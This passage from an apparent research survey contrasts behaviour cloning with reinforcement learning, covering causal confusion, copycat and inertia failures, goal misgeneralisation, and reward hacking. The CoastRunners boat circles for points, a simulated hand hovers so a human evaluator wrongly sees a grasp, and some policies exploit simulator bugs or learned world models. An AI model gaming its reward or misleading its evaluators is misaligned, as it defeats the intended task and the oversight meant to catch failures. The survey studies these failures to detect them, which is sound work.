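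On MountainCar and the hopping robot, the method found the true causes within tens of rollouts and recovered most of the lost performance. On Pong and UpNDown, it matched a clone trained on the same compressed images without the planted number. Performance on Enduro improved too. The experimenters also tried choosing subsets by agreement with the expert, whom they consulted in situations where the candidate policies disagreed most. This worked on MountainCar and the hopping robot, with far fewer questions than DAgger needed, but not on the Atari games. The experimenters suspect that agreement with an expert is an imperfect proxy for reward.

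Cloning produced every candidate policy, and the reward from a few dozen rollouts was enough to reject those that used the misleading cue. A policy trained on reward from the start should therefore rarely learn to brake only when its own brake light is already on.

### Policies that repeat themselves

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, point out that de Haan's experiments all involve one cue, the previous action. They call reliance on it the copycat problem and argue that it accounts for many reported cases of causal confusion. In their example, a recorded driver brakes for many steps at a red light, then accelerates for many more after it turns green. A policy that always repeats the last action gets every step in the recording right except the one at which the light changes, but on the road it never sets off.

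A policy can copy its previous action without receiving that action as an input. If it receives two or more successive images, it can infer what it has just done from the difference between them. Wen and colleagues expect copying when the expert's actions change slowly and the policy can recover past actions from its observations.

One study tested for copying by training a small network to predict a policy's next action from its previous nine actions alone. Across six simulated robots, the clone's actions were always easier to predict than the expert's. The prediction error for the cloned half-cheetah, a running two-legged robot, was about a third of the expert's, and for the cloned humanoid it was about one thirty-eighth. The clones with the most predictable actions also tended to earn the least reward. One cloned walker fell because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent,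 and some cloned half-cheetahs never started to move.

In driving, researchers also call this the inertia problem, a term dating to work by Codevilla and colleagues in 2019, in which a car that has stopped stays stopped. Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, studied it in the CARLA simulator with 100 hours of recorded driving. They withheld the car's speed, so the policy could judge motion only by comparing images. In many of its failures, the clone with access to past images stopped for an obstacle and did not restart before time ran out.

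Past images nevertheless made this driver much better. In regular traffic in the training town, it completed an average of 67.1 routes, compared with 37.6 for a clone that saw only the current image. A single image does not show how fast anything is moving, and knowing this helped the driver more than copying hurt it. De Haan and his co-authors describe worse performance with more information as a give-away symptom of causal confusion. The CARLA result shows that a policy can be causally confused without this symptom.

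Chuang and colleagues found the confusion by changing the cue directly. They took moments when the car was moving and the policy kept driving, and replaced every past image with a copy of the current one. Nothing in the scene required a stop, but the images now suggested a car at rest. The ordinary clone switched to stopping in 40.88% of these cases, compared with 16.18% for their own design. In that design, one part of the network receives the past images and learns to predict only the change from the last action to the next, so memorising the last action does not help. A second part combines this information with the current image to choose the action. The design completed 78.1 routes. DAgger, with 150,000 expert labels, completed 69.7, hardly more than plain cloning, so labelling a policy's own situations does not always remove a copied cue in practice.

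### Newer policies can have the opposite fault

Many current robot policies are diffusion policies, which start from random numbers and refine them step by step into a sequence of actions. The older kind, which Wen and colleagues studied, is a regression policy that outputs a single predicted action. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, compared the two on three simulated manipulation tasks. They trained a small network to predict each action from the one before it and calculated the ratio

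$$\frac{\epsilon_{\text{expert}}}{\epsilon_{\text{policy}}}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the network's prediction error. A ratio above 1 means that the policy's actions follow from its past actions more closely than the expert's do, which suggests copying. The regression policies scored above 1. The diffusion policies scored far below it, with a dependence on past actions 10 to 100 times weaker than the expert's.

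These diffusion policies still did worse when given a longer history, but copying cannot be the reason if they barely use their past actions. Some of the demonstrations contained several ways of doing the same task, and a robot has to remember which one it has started. Torne and colleagues therefore trained the policies to reproduce their past actions as well as predict future ones. Training on all 16 past steps brought the ratio close to the expert's. Over six simulated tasks, it also raised success by more than 60% on average compared with diffusion policies that had the same history but were not trained to reproduce past actions.

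The size of this fault may depend on the training recipe. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) says that the original diffusion-policy recipe already suggested predicting all the past actions in the window, which Torne and colleagues' weaker policies did not do. *BPP* (2026) notes that adding past observations still often harms robot imitation, and that long sequences contain other irrelevant patterns that a policy can learn even when it receives no record of its actions.

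In vision-language-action models, the misleading cue may be the scene. *CofactVLA* (2026) argues that familiar layouts and prominent objects can override the written instruction, because the training data are so unbalanced that the image alone is usually enough to predict the action. As a remedy, it proposes comparing the model's output with the same model's output when given no instruction.

Checking for highly predictable actions is therefore only a partial test for cloning. A cloned diffusion policy would easily escape detection. A reward-trained policy might be wrongly identified as a clone if its reward penalises abrupt changes of action, as rewards for driving often do. The test also requires comparison with recordings of a suitable expert, which an auditor may not have.

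### The same past with a different destination

Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, tried to measure copying in driving without altering any images. In ordinary recordings, a car's last second of movement largely determines where it goes next, so a planner can do well by extending that movement. Zhou and colleagues kept the first second of each recording and gave the car new destinations. A search program built plausible routes by combining going straight, turning and changing lanes, and placed each new goal as far from the start as the original one. This produced about 9,096 test cases from 3,888 scenes in the Waymo Open Dataset, a collection of real traffic recordings.

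The experiment tested three planners in closed loop. The imitation planner, MTR, learned from recorded traffic to predict six possible paths, and on the new destinations it followed whichever path came nearest to the goal. The second planner learned only from reward, and the third learned from reward but also received the features MTR had learned. The reward favoured progress, smooth driving and reaching the destination, and penalised collisions and leaving the road.

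| Test and planner | Reached the goal | Collided | Left the road | Stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original destinations, imitation | 51.0% | 12.2% | 4.1% | 32.7% |
| Original destinations, reward only | 4.4% | 33.9% | 56.0% | 5.7% |
| Original destinations, combined | 58.0% | 27.3% | 14.2% | 0.5% |
| New destinations, imitation | 30.8% | 15.6% | 8.9% | 44.7% |
| New destinations, reward only | 4.1% | 32.8% | 56.3% | 6.8% |
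| New destinations, combined | 49.6% | 22.3% | 26.8% | 1.3% |

Performance dropped far more for the imitation planner than for the combined planner on the new destinations. When the imitation planner followed its most probable path, as it did on the original destinations, it reached only 20.6% of the new ones. The combined planner almost never got stuck, but on the new destinations it left the road three times as often as the imitation planner and collided more often.

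The "stuck" column is not clear evidence of imitation, because the two planners use the goal differently. The combined planner receives the goal as part of its input. MTR's network receives only past movements and the map, and the goal is then used to select among the paths it has proposed. A car can therefore miss a new destination because none of its six paths leads there, whether or not the planner copies its past. "Stuck" also covers every run that did not end in arrival, a collision or a departure from the road, so not all of these cars were standing still.

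The reward-only planner is not a useful comparison. It trained for ten passes over the data and reached about 4% of its goals on each test. Its score hardly changed with the new destinations, but it was already too low to fall much, so the result is little evidence of how much the planner relied on past movement.

### Pong players that watch the wrong paddle

Pong, a table tennis game with two paddles, offers a clear case of causal confusion in reward-trained policies. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) first identified the problem, and *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml et al., 2025) explains how it arises. The game's built-in opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, so the paddle's height nearly always matches the ball's. Policies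 trained by reward learn to use the opponent's paddle to locate the ball. In the 2025 paper's example, a policy that reaches the maximum score in the normal game moves down and misses the ball when the experimenters hide the opponent.

Explanation maps, a popular way of inspecting policies, would not have revealed this. They colour the parts of an image that most affect a policy's output. For the Pong policy, the map highlights the ball and both paddles, so the policy appears to play sensibly. The map does not show how the policy uses that information.

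Dillies and colleagues had a similar problem with their own tool, which infers a game's rules from recorded play. It inferred that the opponent's speed equals the ball's speed, because this simple formula fits the recordings nearly as well as the true, more complicated rule. The two rules are hard to tell apart from recordings alone, so the researchers suggest changing the ball's speed to see whether this directly changes the opponent's movement.

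Like the brake light, the opponent's paddle reflects what matters without affecting which action is right. But the paddle keeps following the ball however the trained policy plays, so relying on it doesn't hurt the policy's performance during training.

### Easier games and lower scores

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) looked for such shortcuts in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. Their test suite, HackAtari, has more than 224 variants of over 33 Atari games, made by overwriting values in the console's memory while the game runs. One variant of Pong freezes the opponent whenever the ball is travelling towards the policy's side. A variant of Freeway, where a chicken crosses a motorway, stops the cars, and a variant of Kangaroo removes the deadly monkeys and coconuts. Other variants change colours or shift the shields in Space Invaders by as little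 as one pixel.

Most variants were meant to be no harder than the original games, because if a policy fails on a harder game, the difficulty alone may explain the failure. For example, a policy that plays the original well should be able to move the chicken between parked cars.

The main comparison used 17 games and about 30 variants. The policies had trained on 200 million frames of the original games, and Blüml and colleagues tested three training seeds of each type for 30 episodes per game, without further learning. Every type lost a significant amount of performance:

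- IMPALA, which has a larger network and collects its training data with many copies of the game in parallel, still scored above the human reference level on average. It nevertheless lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games in the comparison with people.
- DQN, C51, i-DQN and PPO, four standard methods that all used the same smaller network, lost more than IMPALA.
- SCoBots, which translate the image into a list of objects and their relations before choosing an action, had the smallest overall loss, at 20%. On 9 of the 15 games they lost less than 30%. Colour changes hardly affected policies of this object-based type, but most changes to the gameplay did.

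For the human comparison, Blüml and colleagues recruited 128 people online (they give 134 elsewhere in the paper) and assigned each to one of the 15 games. Participants practised for 10 to 15 minutes, played the original game for 15, and then played one variant for 15. Average scores rose sharply on eleven games and noticeably on two. They fell slightly on Bank Heist, whose variant adds police cars that constantly chase the player, and more clearly on Ms. Pac-Man, whose variant has a new maze. Even on the new maze, the reward-trained policies' scores fell more than people's did.

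Blüml and colleagues conclude that the policies consistently rely on shortcuts. The evidence for this is strongest in Pong, where they changed a known cue. A drop on Freeway could instead be ordinary covariate shift, since the policy never saw a stationary car in training, and this need not involve a particular misleading cue. The human scores show that the variants are easy for people, but people already know what a parked car is and, unlike the policies, could keep learning during their 15 minutes.

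The study shows that reward-trained policies commonly play almost perfectly in training and then collapse after a harmless change. It did not test cloned policies, so it doesn't show whether this pattern is more common in one kind of policy than the other.

### Running past the coin

CoinRun shows the same problem with a goal instead of an object's position. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced this platform game, in which the player starts at the far left of a level and must avoid obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Collecting the coin earns the only reward and ends the level. The reward function is exactly what the designers wanted, so the problem is not a flawed reward.

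In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Di Langosco and colleagues trained policies on levels of this kind, then tested them with the coin in random places. The policies still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. A clumsy policy would have died or got stuck, but these kept their skills and used them to reach the wrong place, which is goal misgeneralisation.

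How often a policy collects the coin is a poor measure of whether it is seeking the coin, because a player who runs to the right will touch many coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard policy collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline policy collected it in 55.50%. The small difference could come from the standard policy's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Di Langosco and colleagues accounted for accidental contact by calculating how often a policy would touch an invisible coin. Their policies missed the real coin somewhat less often than this calculation predicts for a completely indifferent policy, so the coin had some influence on them.

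More varied training levels reduce the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the result, then trained policies on levels with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level. These policies then found coins placed anywhere in the level. Because the coin was no longer always at the end during training, a policy that ran to the end could miss it and lose reward.

### Which cues survive each kind of training?

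Behaviour cloning can learn to rely on any cue that predicts the demonstrator's action. Reinforcement learning tends to remove that reliance if acting on the cue loses reward during training, but otherwise creates no pressure to remove it. Whether the reliance is removed therefore depends on whether the cue still works once the policy is in control.

The brake light stops being a useful cue as soon as the policy drives, because it predicts braking only while somebody else decides when to brake. A reward-trained car that waited for the light before braking would crash in its first training runs, and training would make that behaviour less likely. The same applies to a policy that repeats its last action at a traffic light. Signs of the demonstrator's presence are an even clearer case. If the person guiding a robot arm casts a shadow on the table just before each grasp, a clone might learn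 to wait for the shadow, which a policy that trains by itself would never see.

The opponent's paddle in Pong and the coin's position in CoinRun remain reliable cues while the policy learns, because the games produce them in the same way whoever is playing. In the original CoinRun levels, a policy that seeks the coin earns the same reward as an equally skilful one that seeks the end of the level, so the reward does not distinguish the two goals. Recordings of an expert on those levels would not distinguish them either. Clones would therefore probably miss the moved coin too, so missing it should be weak evidence of how a policy was trained.

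A tester who sees a policy repeat its own past actions or fail to restart has some reason to suspect cloning, whereas reliance on a regularity of the environment should point to neither method. This is an inference from the mechanism and from the experiments of de Haan and his co-authors, in which the planted cue was rejected on the basis of reward. None of these studies counted how often well-trained policies of each kind copy their past actions, so the likelihood ratio cannot be estimated from them.

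Policies trained by offline reinforcement learning can also act on a misleading cue, because they get no feedback on their own actions during training. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) describes a Pong expert that hits the ball to the centre only when its opponent is stuck in a corner. The learner cannot see the opponent, so in the recordings shots to the centre appear to win points wherever the opponent is. Standard reward-based methods trained on these recordings did not learn to play well. Neither did a policy that practised in the game with the opponent hidden, so the experiment shows how recordings can mislead a learner, but not that practice would have solved this version of the task.

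A policy trained online with rewards can keep relying on a cue that its own actions create if it rarely tries other actions. Penalties can also teach a policy to stay still, so a reward-trained car's behaviour may look like that of a cloned car with the inertia problem.

### What changing the cue can reveal

Changing a cue, such as by hiding Pong's opponent or moving CoinRun's coin, is a good way to test whether a policy relies on it. However, the result does not show whether the policy learned by behaviour cloning or reinforcement learning, because either method could have taught it to use that cue.

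A policy may fail in an altered situation even if it does not rely on the altered feature. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), who look for causal confusion in reward-trained policies in *ReCCoVER*, warn that the change may make the task harder or even impossible, for instance by moving the goal out of reach. They therefore train additional policies that each see only some of the features. If the original policy fails in the altered situation and one that ignores the suspicious feature succeeds, the task is still feasible and the feature is probably to blame. Each situation needs its own comparison, because a feature can be misleading in one and necessary in another. In their medical example, arm pain should not affect the treatment of a heart attack but matters a great deal for an injured arm.

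That check requires retraining, as does comparing clones with and without past images, so an auditor who has only the finished policy can do neither. The auditor can still choose changes that keep each part of the scene familiar. In Pong, removing the opponent leaves a blank space that is new to the policy. Placing the opponent at the top of the screen and the ball at the bottom keeps both familiar, so a miss would be better evidence that the policy relies on the connection between them.

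Changing what the policy appears to have done in the past is more likely to separate the two kinds of training. The frozen images that Chuang and colleagues used could test any driving policy that sees several frames. But nobody in these studies ran the test on reward-trained cars, so the likelihood ratio is unknown. Those cars might fail it too, since their training also never includes a moving car whose camera shows a standstill.

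A restart test avoids this problem because it needs no false images. The tester lets the car stop behind an obstacle, removes the obstacle, and records whether the car sets off within a fixed time. A cloned copycat will tend to wait, whereas a reward-trained car has usually had to start from rest many times. To distinguish copying from a general tendency to stay still, the tester can also start the car at rest with no earlier images, if its design allows this. A copycat may then drive away, but a car that has learned to avoid penalties by standing still should stay where it is. A policy that sees only the current image and no speed reading usually cannot infer its last action, so a normal restart would not count against cloning.

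## How do reward-trained policies come to exploit the reward or the environment?

A reward-trained car that stands still to avoid collision penalties has learned well, but its reward was badly chosen. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term in its title as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Many researchers call this reward hacking. The fault can lie in the reward formula, in the measurements it relies on, or in the simulator where the policy trains.

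### A formula that pays for the wrong thing

In the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, players earn points by hitting targets along the course, and the game does not directly reward progress towards the finish. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a policy trained on this score. The researchers had assumed the score would reflect finishing the race. Instead, the boat found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored on average 20% more than human players.

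Reinforcement learning can reach this behaviour in small steps. A boat that steers almost at random sometimes hits a target, and training makes the actions before the hit more likely. Once the boat hits targets reliably, turning back towards one that is about to reappear can earn points sooner than going on to the next, so training makes turning back more likely too.

Krakovna and her co-authors classify the targets as a shaping reward, which is an extra payment meant to guide a policy towards the real goal. Such payments can change which policy is best unless they are potential-based, meaning that each one equals the change in some measure of progress Φ:

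$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Here $s$ and $s'$ are the states before and after a step, and γ is the discount factor. Without discounting, these shaping rewards sum to zero around any closed loop. If Φ were the distance covered along the course, the boat would lose on one half of its circle whatever shaping reward it gained on the other.

A simulated robot arm learned to exploit a similar gap in its reward. *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) describes a task in which the arm had to grasp a red block and stack it on a blue one. According to Krakovna and colleagues, the reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face while the arm was not touching the block. That face is one block's height above the table when the red block sits on the blue one. If the blocks are equally tall, it is at the same height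 when the red block lies upside down on the table. The arm learned to flip the block, which is much easier than stacking it.

A better formula would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Popov and colleagues report policies that robustly grasp and stack blocks, so the flip did not mean the task was too hard to learn.

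### What makes a proxy hackable

Skalse and colleagues define hackability by comparing pairs of policies. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of policy π under the true reward function, and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected total under the proxy. In a given environment, the two reward functions are hackable relative to a set of policies Π if Π contains two policies, π and π′, for which

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

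In words, the proxy ranks π above π′ and the true reward ranks them the other way round.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy gives a reward of 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, cleaning only the attic earns more proxy reward than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (1 against 0) but less true reward (1 against 2), so the proxy is hackable. Adding a reward of 1 for the bedroom makes the proxy unhackable, because no set of rooms then earns more proxy reward but less true reward than another.

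This safety depends on the robot always making the same choice. A policy that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise cleans nothing gets 0.5 from both the proxy and the true reward. A policy that always cleans the kitchen gets 0 from the proxy and 1 from the true reward, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders. Because of such mixtures, the theorem of Skalse and colleagues on stochastic policies rules out almost every proxy. For finite sets of policies, they prove that there is always an unhackable proxy that is not constant and does not rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this second proof by excluding a rare special case.

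By this definition, almost every reward that engineers use is hackable, including many that work well. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) therefore argues that a definition needs a threshold for the true reward. Its own definition, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, starts with a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and a proxy $\tilde r$ that correlates with the true reward $r$ under that policy. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy:

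$$J_r(\pi^*_{\tilde r})<J_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Whether the circling boat does worse depends on the reference it is compared with. If the true reward is 1 for finishing the race, the boat does worse than human players, who mostly finish, but no worse than an untrained boat that drifts and never finishes.

### A measurement that can be fooled

Even a correct objective can fail if the measurements are misleading. Krakovna and her co-authors give an example from 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues, in which the reward came from a reward model, a network that predicts human judgements of a policy's behaviour. The designers wanted a simulated hand to grasp a ball, but the hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, where it appeared to the human evaluator to be grasping it.

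The evaluator was right to approve of grasping, but the camera view did not show how far the hand was from the ball, so hovering in the right place looked like success. A real grasp takes more precise control and would have earned no more reward. A second camera at the side would have shown the gap.

Reward models can also be wrong about situations that nobody has judged. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) cites experiments by Ibarz and colleagues on Atari games, including Montezuma's Revenge. When the experimenters stopped updating the reward model, training eventually produced policies with a high predicted score and a low actual one. Further human feedback can correct such errors as they appear. Learned rewards that score a robot's success from camera images have the same weakness.

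### A simulator with a bug

In the Atari game Riverraid, a plane flies over a river and scores points by destroying enemies. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained policies on a different reward that favoured surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Some of these policies exploited a bug that stops the plane at the start of the level while the simulator keeps running. The motionless plane survives without shooting, so it collects a high reward.

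The exploit needed both the bug and a reward for staying alive. Without the bug, this reward did no harm. Larger networks flew more skilfully and survived longer, which also raised their score in the original game because the plane earns points for passing checkpoints. The bug would probably have done little harm under the original score, since a motionless plane passes no checkpoints.

In another of Krakovna and her co-authors' examples, a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They count this as specification gaming too, because they regard the training environment as part of the task's specification. They trace the problem to a false assumption about the environment, and say designers can make such assumptions about the real world too, for instance by overlooking security holes in a traffic-routing system.

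Exploits can appear late, after optimisation improves. Skalse and colleagues mention a simulated running robot, the half-cheetah, that learned to cartwheel after researchers improved the optimisation, and moved so well that it broke the simulator. Policies can also exploit environments whose physics works correctly. Pan and colleagues recount a hide-and-seek experiment by Baker and colleagues (2020) in which the hiders learned to run away endlessly when there was no penalty for leaving the play area.

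### More capable policies can earn less true reward

The Riverraid policies came from a larger study in which Pan and colleagues wrote nine proxy rewards for four environments, trained policies on each proxy, and then measured the true reward, which they had defined separately. In the traffic environment, the policy controls the acceleration of a few cars among simulated human drivers. In the epidemic environment, it raises, lowers or maintains the level of social-distancing rules each day. In the diabetes environment, it chooses an insulin dose every five minutes. In the main experiment, they increased the networks' parameter counts by two to four orders of magnitude.

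| Environment | Fault in the proxy reward | True reward fell | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | penalises acceleration too little | no | no |
| Traffic | penalises lane changes too little | yes | yes |
| Traffic | uses average speed instead of journey time | yes | yes |
| Traffic | measures speed only near the merge | yes | yes |
| Epidemic | gives too little weight to health | no | no |
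| Epidemic | ignores political cost | yes | yes |
| Riverraid | gives too little weight to smooth movement | no | no |
| Riverraid | adds a penalty for shooting | no | no |
| Diabetes | uses medical risk instead of cost | yes | no |

In a sudden change, the policy behaved differently above a certain network size and the true reward dropped sharply. The clearest case is the traffic policy trained on average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge onto the motorway, which slowed the other cars slightly, while larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged.

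When the reward is average speed, stopping can earn more than merging, as an invented example shows. Suppose ten cars on the motorway slow from 30 to 27 metres per second to let an eleventh merge, so that the average speed of all eleven is 27. If the eleventh car stops instead, the other ten keep driving at 30 and the average is 300/11, or about 27.3. Over 2.7 km, merging gives every car a journey of 100 seconds. Stopping cuts this to 90 seconds for ten cars, but the eleventh never arrives. Even if its journey counts as only 300 seconds because the simulation ends then, the average journey time rises to 109 seconds.

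In the epidemic simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before many people were in intensive care. This kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but the true reward also penalised the political damage from imposing strict rules when the public saw little sign of illness.

Whether the diabetes result counts as a failure depends more on what we assume the designer wants. Larger networks gave more insulin and reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, which a doctor who cared only about health would call an improvement. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because their true reward is the patient's expected cost, based on $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. At those prices, preventing one visit saves money only if it takes fewer than about 4,200 extra units.

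A policy can also become more capable without a larger network. In traffic, letting the policy choose its acceleration more finely left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. In the epidemic, more testing gave the policy better information but slightly lowered the true reward. In Riverraid, when the proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement, longer training raised both rewards at first and then lowered the true reward, although larger networks had not lowered it with this proxy.

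Checking beforehand that the proxy correlated with the true reward would not have prevented these failures. Pan and colleagues calculated the correlation over 30 rollouts of each policy and found it positive in most cases where the true reward later fell. The correlation was lower for fully trained policies than for those at the start of training. A proxy can track the true reward during ordinary driving but diverge from it on the unusual behaviour a policy eventually learns.

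The experiment shows that a small or briefly trained policy can behave well under a reward that a more capable one would exploit. It doesn't show how often engineers' rewards fail in practice, because the researchers chose the rewards' faults deliberately.

### Training inside a learned world model

Engineers can repair bugs in a hand-written simulator once they find them. Many recent methods instead train policies inside a learned world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. This model can be wrong anywhere, particularly where it had little training data.

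*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adapts the definition of hackability to world models, calling a model exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment. The paper proves that if policies can use any random mixture of actions, a learned transition model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the real one does or one of the two gives every policy the same value. Comparing only nearly optimal policies does not prevent this. The theorem covers finite numbers of situations and actions. Like the theorem on hackable rewards, it does not show that training will find a pair of policies whose order is reversed.

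Small reversals may not matter, so the paper also calculates how far ahead a policy can plan before a large one becomes possible. Suppose that each step earns between 0 and 1. Let δ be the greatest difference between the two models' probabilities for what happens next, and call a reversal large if both models see a difference of more than ε between the policies, in opposite directions. No large reversal is possible as long as

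$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\le\;\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

The left side is the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps whose rewards matter. When ε is 1, the limit is 11 steps if the probabilities differ by at most 1%, and 101 steps if they differ by at most 0.01%. Making the model a hundred times more accurate therefore extends the safe horizon only about ninefold.

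Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (*WoVR*, 2026) observed the problem while fine-tuning vision-language-action models. They recorded rollouts of a cloned policy and used them to train a video generator to predict the next images from the policy's actions. They then trained the policy inside the generated video, using a classifier to detect success from the images. In one example, the video shows a successful grasp while the real arm fails, so training strengthens the wrong actions.

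The errors grow because the generator uses its own images as input for the next ones, so error compounds in the simulator instead of the policy. On recorded rollouts, a standard measure of visual difference from the true images rose from 0.047 over 128 frames to 0.091 over 512. Reinforcement learning adds a second difficulty because, as the policy changes, its actions become less like those in the generator's training data.

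Jiang and colleagues plotted the policy's success in the world model against its success in the actual task environment, in this case LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. Success in the world model kept rising while success in LIBERO lagged behind. After they retrained the world model on 1,000 rollouts of the updated policy, the two curves agreed more closely.

Further tests on two groups of LIBERO tasks checked whether the new rollouts helped only because they added data. The cloned policy succeeded in 50.0% of attempts on average. Practice in a world model trained on 1,500 of its rollouts raised this to 75.8%. Adding another 1,000 rollouts from the same clone to the world model's training data raised it only to 77.5%, but when the extra 1,000 came from the updated policy, success reached 82.5%. Data on the policy's new behaviour therefore helped more than extra data on its old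 behaviour, although even an imperfect world model was very useful.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, left the world model unchanged and reduced the reward for dubious predictions. Their method gives each short piece of video a score $H$ between 0 and 1 for how unreliable it seems, and replaces the reward $R$ with

$$\hat R=(1-\alpha H)\,R$$

where α sets the strength of the correction. If α is 1 and $H$ is 0.5, an imagined success earns half the usual reward. On three groups of LIBERO tasks, average success rose from 48.7% for the clone to 63.7%, compared with 60.9% for their reproduction of *WoVR* without retraining the world model. In two tasks on a real robot, their policy succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts and the reproduction in 29, which is too small a difference to settle which is better. The score is itself a proxy, built from measures such as image quality and consistency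 of motion, so a policy could in principle learn to exploit it too.

These improvements are only indirect evidence of exploitation, because random errors in the reward would also slow learning. The gap between imagined and actual success is more direct evidence, but the policy may have drifted into situations that the world model predicts badly, without gaining much from any particular error.

### Extreme and rapidly changing actions

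A reward-trained controller may also use more force than its task needs. Suppose a motor accepts any command $u$ between −1 and 1, and in the current situation the expected future reward changes by about $bu$. If commands cost nothing, the best command is always at one of the limits: 1 if $b$ is positive and −1 if it is negative, however small $b$ is. If the reward function subtracts a penalty of $cu^2$, the best command is

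$$u^*=\frac{b}{2c}$$

unless this lies outside the limits. With $b=0.02$ and $c=0.05$, it is 0.2.

When a joint is close to its target and repeatedly overshoots, $b$ keeps changing sign. The controller then jumps between −1 and 1 without the penalty, but moves only between −0.2 and 0.2 with it. Control engineers call switching between the limits bang-bang control. It can be the fastest way to move something, but it strains real motors and gears. Training in a simulator that ignores wear, heat and delays in the motor does not discourage it.

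This calculation explains why extreme actions can increase reward, but there is less evidence of how often they occur. *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (2017) reports unnatural movements in a simulated hand trained only by reinforcement learning. In experiments by Pan and colleagues, giving too little weight to smoothness eventually lowered the true reward in Riverraid, but penalising acceleration too little did not lower it in the traffic environment.

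Rapid changes can also come from the random noise that reinforcement learning adds to actions so that the policy tries new ones. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR+*, found that independent noise on each action in a sequence made a robot's movements jittery and could worsen a world model's predictions. They instead applied the same random shift to the whole sequence, which made the movement smoother without changing the amount of exploration per action. A tester should therefore switch off exploration noise before concluding that the policy has learned to jitter.

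A policy cloned from human demonstrations has few full-force reversals to copy, so bang-bang control should suggest reinforcement learning. Smooth movement is much weaker evidence of cloning, because rewards often penalise abrupt actions.

### What an observer would see

A policy that exploits a loophole earns a high proxy reward without achieving the intended outcome. Skalse and colleagues describe a typical pattern in which the proxy and true rewards both rise early in training, then the true reward collapses while the proxy keeps rising. An engineer with the training records and a way to measure the intended outcome can see this directly.

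The behaviour also tends to be repeatable and competent. The boat times its turns to meet targets as they reappear, and the hand stays in the small region where it hides the gap. A cloned arm with compounding errors instead drifts further from its path. Repeatability alone does not distinguish the two kinds of policy, though, since a cloned arm that never leaves its resting position is also repeatable.

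Closing the loophole should remove the behaviour, but not always immediately. If a programmer fixes the Riverraid bug, the plane can no longer stay at the start of the level, so the trick fails in the next rollout. But changing the reward formula has no immediate effect on a trained policy, which usually does not receive the reward as an input. The arm would keep flipping blocks until someone retrained it with the better formula. If it then stacked the blocks instead, that would be strong evidence that the old reward had caused the flipping. An auditor who cannot retrain the policy can use this test only for exploits that depend on the environment.

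A simpler way to look for environment exploits is to move the policy to another simulator or to a real robot. A walking robot that slides along on hooked legs should no longer be able to move that way if the new physics is more accurate. But covariate shift can also make a policy fail after such a move, even if it uses no exploit. The tester should therefore change one suspected fault at a time, such as ground friction, and keep everything else as it was in training.

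### When the tester does not know the proxy reward

A tester who sees only that a car stays still on a slip road instead of merging cannot tell whether its policy is maximising average speed, lacks the skill to find a gap, or is a behaviour clone with the inertia problem. Knowing that the reward was average speed would make the first explanation much more likely. Similarly, a flipped block looks like a clumsy attempt at stacking to anyone who does not know that the policy was rewarded for height.

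The tester can't solve this by finding a reward that the behaviour maximises, because a reward function can, in principle, make any behaviour optimal, a result that Skalse and colleagues cite from Leike and colleagues. A reward for standing still would explain all three cars. The tester has to consider only rewards that an engineer might plausibly write, such as speed, height or survival time, and work out where they predict different actions. For example, a reward for average speed favours merging when the motorway is empty. A car that waits in traffic but drives on when the road is empty fits that reward better than the inertia problem, although a cautious driver would do the same.

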